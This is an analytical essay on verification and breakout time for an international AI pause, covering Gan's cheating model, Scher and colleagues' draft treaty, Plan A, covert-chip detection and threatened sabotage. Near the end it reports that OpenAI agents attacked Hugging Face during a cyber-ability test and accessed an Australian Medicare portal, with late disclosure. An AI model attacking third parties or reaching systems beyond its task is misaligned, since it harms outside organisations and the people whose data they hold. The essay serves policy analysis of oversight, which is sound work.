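| Lead that would be decisive, in months of full-speed progress | Last month at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 6 | Never |
| 9 | 5.7 |
| 12 | 12.4 |
| 18 | 22.8 |

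This result is uncomfortable for an agreement between the United States and China, because a narrower gap between them would make the pause harder to police. It also suggests that a leading country that shares its chips or methods as part of a bargain would have less time to respond.

The leader could cheat as well. In the main example, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If this response time also shrinks as the leader gains compute, the limit moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

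### Overtaking and winning

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative, and the results depend heavily on them. The same model also simulates the danger of AI development directly, and there a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, twice the figure used in the payoffs. If governments believed the higher number, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than join the race. Until about six months of safety research had been done, its threat to resume would not be credible and monitoring would not deter cheating. Cooperation would then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

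The model also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36-month pause. The follower passes the leader's frozen level after a year, but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and in month 39.6 is still the first to build AI better than the top human experts in every field. If only reaching that level first matters, the follower's breakout fails even though nobody responded to it.

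A temporary lead may be enough for the follower, depending on what it can do with it. A country that was ahead in cyber attacks for two years could use them during that time, perhaps against the leader's data centres. If the danger comes only from superintelligence, the shorter catch-up times exaggerate the threat from a weak follower, though not from a rival with equal compute.

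## Setting limits and detecting violations when the estimate is uncertain

The fifth premise of the comparison with Iran is that other governments can respond before a violator finishes. Nobody can calculate breakout time for AI well enough to check this directly, so an agreement needs a margin for error. The main proposals would provide this margin in different ways, from caps on what a model may do to threats against data centres.

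### A cap that leaves two or three years

A proposal published online in September 2026 follows the Iran deal's method most closely. Negotiators would first choose a breakout time, then cap the capability of permitted models low enough to provide it. The breakout period would end when AI could improve itself without human help or could help someone carry out a biological attack. The target is two to three years, compared with the one year negotiators wanted for Iran. The author expects the estimate to be wrong and wants the true breakout time to be at least a year.

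The author would rather aim for a breakout time of three years and get one than aim for one and get four months. In both cases, the result is a third of the target. An error of that size would turn a two-year target into eight months, so only the top of the proposed range protects the one-year minimum.

Today's best models are already too capable for such a cap. The author thinks developers are one to two years from fully automated self-improvement at the current pace, and wants them to destroy the weights of leading models such as GPT-6. A violator could still start from the best open-weight models, which the author estimates are six to eight months behind. Adding the two intervals gives a breakout time of 18 to 32 months, which may be less than two years and is always less than three. Limits on chips would have to make up the difference. If the speed of research rises with the square root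 of compute, as Gan assumes, taking away three quarters of a violator's chips would double its breakout time.

The cap would also change. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority running the pause could ban a model that had been legal and order its owner to delete it.

Nobody can estimate the breakout time to within a factor of three, which is a fair objection to basing limits on it. In the earlier example of a single training run, plausible errors in three inputs shortened the estimate from 289 days to five. But every limit implies some breakout time, and a movable cap at least lets the authority correct its mistakes. Lowering the cap works only if companies really delete their models, however. A company could keep a copy, and no inspector could prove that none survived, so a lower cap would do least to slow the party most likely to cheat. It seems safer to get most of the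 margin from limits on chips, which inspectors can count.

### Fixed limits on training and research

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets training limits that its drafters think are low enough to be safe, and bans research that would make those limits obsolete. This doesn't require anyone to estimate how far away superintelligence is. The treaty still implies a kind of breakout time, because it limits both how many chips may stay outside monitored buildings and how much training is allowed.

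The largest unmonitored group is 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains in 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips achieve half of that:

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP a second

10²⁴ / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

(The four years given earlier for 16 chips assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which is half as fast.)

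The two-year figure applies to a model trained from scratch, but a violator would probably start with an open-weight model. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones whose weights are public. The draft therefore sets a lower limit, 10²³ FLOP, for further training of existing models. Sixteen chips would pass that limit in 73 days.

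The same calculation for larger hidden sites shows where inspectors would have the most trouble:

| Hidden H100s | Time to pass the limit for existing models | Time to pass the limit for new models | How hard the site is to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 12 days | 4 months | Starting to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
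| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |

A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice and could train a forbidden model in less than two weeks. Because the limits are deliberately low, a model that exceeds them does not necessarily have dangerous capabilities.

The ban on research is meant to stop these times from shrinking. If methods kept improving by a factor of three a year, the limit on an unmonitored group would have to fall from 16 chips to about five after the first year and fewer than two after the second to keep the same level of protection. A sudden advance would be worse. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. An advance of that size would let 16 chips complete training in about 100 days that would take them two years with today's methods, possibly with no warning.

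One objection, framed in terms of breakout time, is that a country could expel the inspectors and use the chips they had been monitoring. In theory, 100,000 H100s would pass the limit for new models in about three hours. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reply in their draft that strong verification, backed by governments willing to enforce the agreement, should be enough, and that keeping the chips lets people go on using safe AI.

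This reply depends on how fast enforcement works. The draft would gather chips in known buildings, partly to make them easier for others to disable, and it allows for devices that switch chips off remotely. Scher and colleagues think secure versions of these devices, which are not ready yet, would take two to five years to develop, though fitting them to chips already in use might take only one or two. Until then, governments could respond to an open breakout only with sanctions, which are slow, or attacks.

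Changing the limits would also take time. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could tighten a limit at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the same plan, has a council of 15 members who vote by majority if they cannot agree within 24 hours. That is much quicker, but the two countries with the most advanced AI could be outvoted on limits to their own programmes, and they might therefore refuse to join.

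### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The United States and China would control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries could audit. Like Scher and colleagues' draft, Plan A would let factories keep making chips under supervision, but it would also let developers build more capable AI as the two countries raised the permitted level together. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre.

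Scott Alexander, who helped write Plan A, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the project expects inspectors to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In his worst case, China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses them to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The project calculates that China would then need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate is as long as a decade mainly because a covert project would have only a small share of the world's computing. In one branch of the scenario, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s at the beginning of 2029, when the world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research. The project therefore has about 1/200 of the research computing. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, the project works about 14 times more slowly and would need about 14 years to do what the rest of the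 world could do in one.

The estimates in the project's supplement on covert projects are less certain than the single figure of a decade suggests. The supplement estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent (an 80 per cent interval) of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection. With that many chips, the simple calculation gives about eight years instead of 14.

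The choice of end point matters even more. At the speeds assumed earlier for large training runs, 500,000 H100s could repeat the estimated training of GPT-5 in about three days. Plan A may give the world a decade before a hidden project could overtake everyone else, but it gives almost no protection against a hidden model as good as those of 2025. Overtaking everyone else is a reasonable end point if only superintelligence is catastrophic, but a government mainly worried about cyberattacks would need to estimate the time to a less capable model.

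Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind an industry with 100 million, but under a halt it might lead the world because everyone else had stopped. The drawback of Plan A is that the legal chips themselves become dangerous if the deal collapses. One of its authors estimates about a 50 per cent chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years, and about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project overtakes it or is on course to.

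To reduce the first danger, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its exposed chips before the other could seize them, and both would fall back on smaller reserves agreed in advance. This could work well if both governments wanted to return to the earlier balance. But a government that expected the deal to collapse might start forbidden training before destroying any chips. It would have more chips than when the deal began, so the others would have less time to respond, as in Gan's model of a pause.

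Some critics think the monitoring in Plan A is aimed at the wrong thing. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argues that researchers who can publish freely will probably find a learning method so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. This critic wants to restrict advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and have the United States and China place officials in each other's laboratories. Defenders answer that Plan A already includes measures to slow such research, and that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether AI is safe. One defender adds that if both governments learned of such a method, each could use it in secret.

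That last point is a strong argument against the critic's remedy, but it doesn't support the estimate of a decade. If a new method needed only a tenth of the compute, 500,000 hidden chips could do the work of five million using current methods.

### Finding a covert project

Plan A and the draft by Scher and colleagues both rely on finding chips that their owner wants to hide. A violator also has to hide its staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research. That makes it practical to interview them, protect whistleblowers among them and notice if a group stops publishing or leaves its usual work.

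*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes 28 ways to verify limits on research. One group is for identifying covert projects, while others cover declared organisations, declared chips and the wider spread of dangerous knowledge. The paper ranks the methods within each group by an informal judgement of costs and benefits, so the ranking can help a government decide what to fund first but not estimate how many months detection would take.

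The most common estimate is that intelligence services could find a site with about 10,000 H100s. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses this figure but warns that it comes from a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection at this scale is possible but does not establish the smallest detectable site. *How to Catch a GPU* also says that it did not sufficiently investigate cases where the owner is actively hiding the site. This is a serious gap, because inspectors would be looking for such sites.

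Using several detection methods is better than using one, but the benefit is smaller if they tend to fail for the same reason. If power records, chip sales and whistleblowers each had an independent 50 per cent chance of revealing a project within a year, the chance that all three missed it would be 12.5 per cent. But a state that falsified its power records would probably also control the sales records and watch its staff. In the extreme case, where the three methods always failed together, the chance of a miss would still be 50 per cent.

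Detecting hidden chips gets harder as the total number of chips grows. To rule out 500,000 hidden chips among 200 million, inspectors have to account for 99.75 per cent of the total. Among 400 million, they have to account for 99.875 per cent, which halves the percentage error they can tolerate. A country planning to cheat might therefore support a high limit on everyone's chip production.

### Notice before leaving

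All these methods are for parties that pretend to comply. A party might instead leave openly, as the NPT allows with three months' notice. Lennart Finke has proposed four months for an AI agreement, based on the time needed to build a data centre. During the notice period, the other parties could prepare to resume their own work, so the party that left would not gain a head start.

A four-month notice period is sensible if the departing country has to build a data centre before it can do anything dangerous. A country that already has a data centre full of monitored chips can begin dangerous work as soon as the inspectors leave, so the notice period adds four months of warning only if the chips stay under inspection until the last day.

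A country that planned to cheat would have little reason to give notice. North Korea showed how weak a notice requirement can be. When it left the NPT in January 2003, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day of notice, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect.

Even so, a notice period makes a violation easier to prove. If the agreement requires four months' notice, any country that removes the inspectors without it has broken the agreement, whatever it says about its plans. Other countries can start to respond without first arguing about what the chips are for. Governments would still have to decide on their response before anyone gave notice, because four months is only slightly longer than the three months that the Iran deal's procedures could have taken after an open dash.

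### Threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a way to shorten the response. Under the proposal, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", states would deter one another from racing to dominate AI by threatening to sabotage any project that tried. The sabotage would begin with covert cyberattacks on a training run and could escalate to bombing the data centre.

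It sets no target for breakout time. The attacker only has to notice the project and disable it before it finishes, and a cyberattack prepared in advance might take hours. A threat of this kind could therefore work with a much shorter breakout time than a threat of sanctions.

The difficulty is deciding when to attack. Suppose a rival promised to attack any company whose AI had doubled the pace of the company's research. METR estimated that AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a factor of about two, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so even with METR's unusual access, the rival could not have known whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. If each state kept its threshold secret, a developer could also cross one by accident.

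Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree in advance which projects are acceptable, and to have limited forms of sabotage available so that they can respond first with something less than a missile strike. Their idea works best with a trigger that everyone can see, such as expelling inspectors or moving chips out of a monitored building. Those triggers depend on an inspection agreement, so sabotage could help enforce one but could not replace it. Sabotage also destroys information about what the target still has. After the attacks on Iran, inspectors lost track of its uranium. Similarly, a developer whose data centre burned down might still have copies of its model weights that nobody could find.

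### False alarms and missed violations

The two kinds of error have very different consequences. If governments miss a violation, the violator may complete its breakout. If they respond to one that did not happen, they punish a party that kept its word and may destroy the agreement. Both errors occurred with Iraq. In 1990 inspectors did not know that Iraq had ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb, and in 2003 the United States invaded it over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

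When violations are rare, most alarms are false even if the inspectors are good. Suppose they monitor 1,000 sites, one of which is hiding forbidden training, and their checks catch 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flag 2 per cent of innocent sites. The expected number of alarms is about 20 from innocent sites and 0.9 from the guilty one, so any given alarm has about a 4 per cent chance of being real.

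Whether governments should act on a 4 per cent chance depends on the action. Twenty unnecessary inspections are a nuisance, but 20 unnecessary cyberattacks could start a war. The usual way to weigh this is to compare the expected costs:

act if p × cost of a missed violation > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

Here p is the chance that the alarm is real. If missing a violation is 50 times as bad as responding wrongly, governments should act whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2 per cent. They would then act on every alarm in the example and be wrong about 22 times out of 23. People who consider superintelligence an extinction risk may think a factor of 50 is far too low, and a higher factor justifies acting on even weaker evidence. However, a government wrongly accused 22 times would probably leave, so the harm from a false alarm has to include the possible loss of the agreement.

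If a second check is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the chance that a site flagged twice is in violation rises to about 67 per cent. But if both checks must flag a site, they catch only 81 per cent of violations, and the second check takes time. If each takes two months, an agreement with a breakout time of 12 months leaves eight months for a response, while one with a breakout time of four months leaves none. A longer breakout time therefore helps innocent parties too, because others can check twice before acting.

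Real alarms would be more ambiguous than this. A shortfall of chips could mean that a company had lost some records, sold old machines or begun a covert project. Someone has to decide which explanation is right, and governments that distrust each other may interpret the same shortfall differently.

### What inspectors learn

Closer inspection reduces both kinds of error, but it can also reveal information a violator needs. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would have to report all the training code and give staff of the treaty's technical body supervised access to the data. The staff could not take storage devices away, and the developer would log what they saw, but they could still remember a good idea. If that idea reached a rival, the rival would need less compute for its next model, which would shorten its breakout time.

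The two versions of the plan treat this risk differently. In Scher and colleagues' version, the technical body would share information about declared runs with the United States and China so that each could check the other's compliance. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would keep this information within the agency unless the agency found a violation. This protects secrets better, but governments would have to trust the agency to check compliance, and the great powers have seldom been willing to rely on an international body for that.

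One of Plan A's authors has made rough guesses at how the trade-off might work:

| Who can see training methods | Share of AI progress that covert projects could use | Share of important safety information that reaches the outside world |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 38% | 90% |
| Isolated auditors, who publish agreed findings | 24% | 40% |
| Isolated auditors, who send only an occasional yes or no | 7% | 0% |

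These are one person's guesses, but the direction is surely right. In the bottom row, the public would learn that a model had passed but could not judge the reasons. In the top row, outside experts could examine the methods, and a covert project could copy them. Plan A favours something close to the top row because it expects most permitted progress to come from more computing, which a covert project cannot copy. A leak would be much more dangerous under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which relies on fixed limits on the size of training runs that a better method could make obsolete.

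Inspectors can use an accurate register of where a country keeps its chips, but so can anyone who wants to bomb those sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that sensitive sites could rely more on automatic instruments and less on foreign visitors. But *How to Catch a GPU* notes that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may limit verification before technology does.

### Warning inside a company

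Developers' own tests could provide the earliest warning that a model is becoming dangerous. Anthropic's first safety policy, published in 2023, required tests whenever "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for improvements in method, had risen fourfold. To leave a margin, the warning was meant to come while a model still needed another sixfold increase to become dangerous. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the same arithmetic applies to any scheme that combines periodic tests with a safety margin.

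In the worst case, a model falls just short of the alarm in one test, and its effective compute grows fourfold before the next. Only a further 1.5-fold increase then separates it from the danger level. If each year a company's compute grows fourfold and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and that increase takes about two months. If methods become ten times as efficient each year, it takes less than six weeks.

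Testing on a fixed schedule works similarly. Charnock and colleagues proposed reports at least every 90 days, during which effective compute would grow by a factor of about 1.9 at the slower rate and 2.5 at the faster one. A sixfold margin would comfortably cover either if growth were steady. But effective compute can grow much faster during a single large training run, and a test may miss some of what a model can do.

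A warning inside a company helps other governments only if the company recognises it and passes it on. OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives some idea of how long this can take. Between 11 and 13 July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found that its own agents had probably been responsible only on 20 July, about a week after the attack. In another case, OpenAI told the Australian government about access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, nearly three months after it happened.

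These incidents were not treaty violations, and no arms-control agreement required OpenAI to watch for them or report them within a fixed time, so they are poor evidence of how fast inspectors would work. But OpenAI was investigating its own systems, with access that no foreign inspector would have, and in the first case the victim announced the attack before OpenAI had traced it. A company with something to hide would presumably be slower to help.

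If breakout took a year, a week's delay would matter little, but a three-month delay would take up a quarter of that time. Three months is also longer than the 73 days in which 16 unmonitored chips could pass the draft treaty's limit for existing models. An agreement could require companies to report such incidents to the governments concerned within days. That would be much cheaper than removing enough chips to add three months to everyone's breakout time, but it wouldn't help if a company chose not to report.
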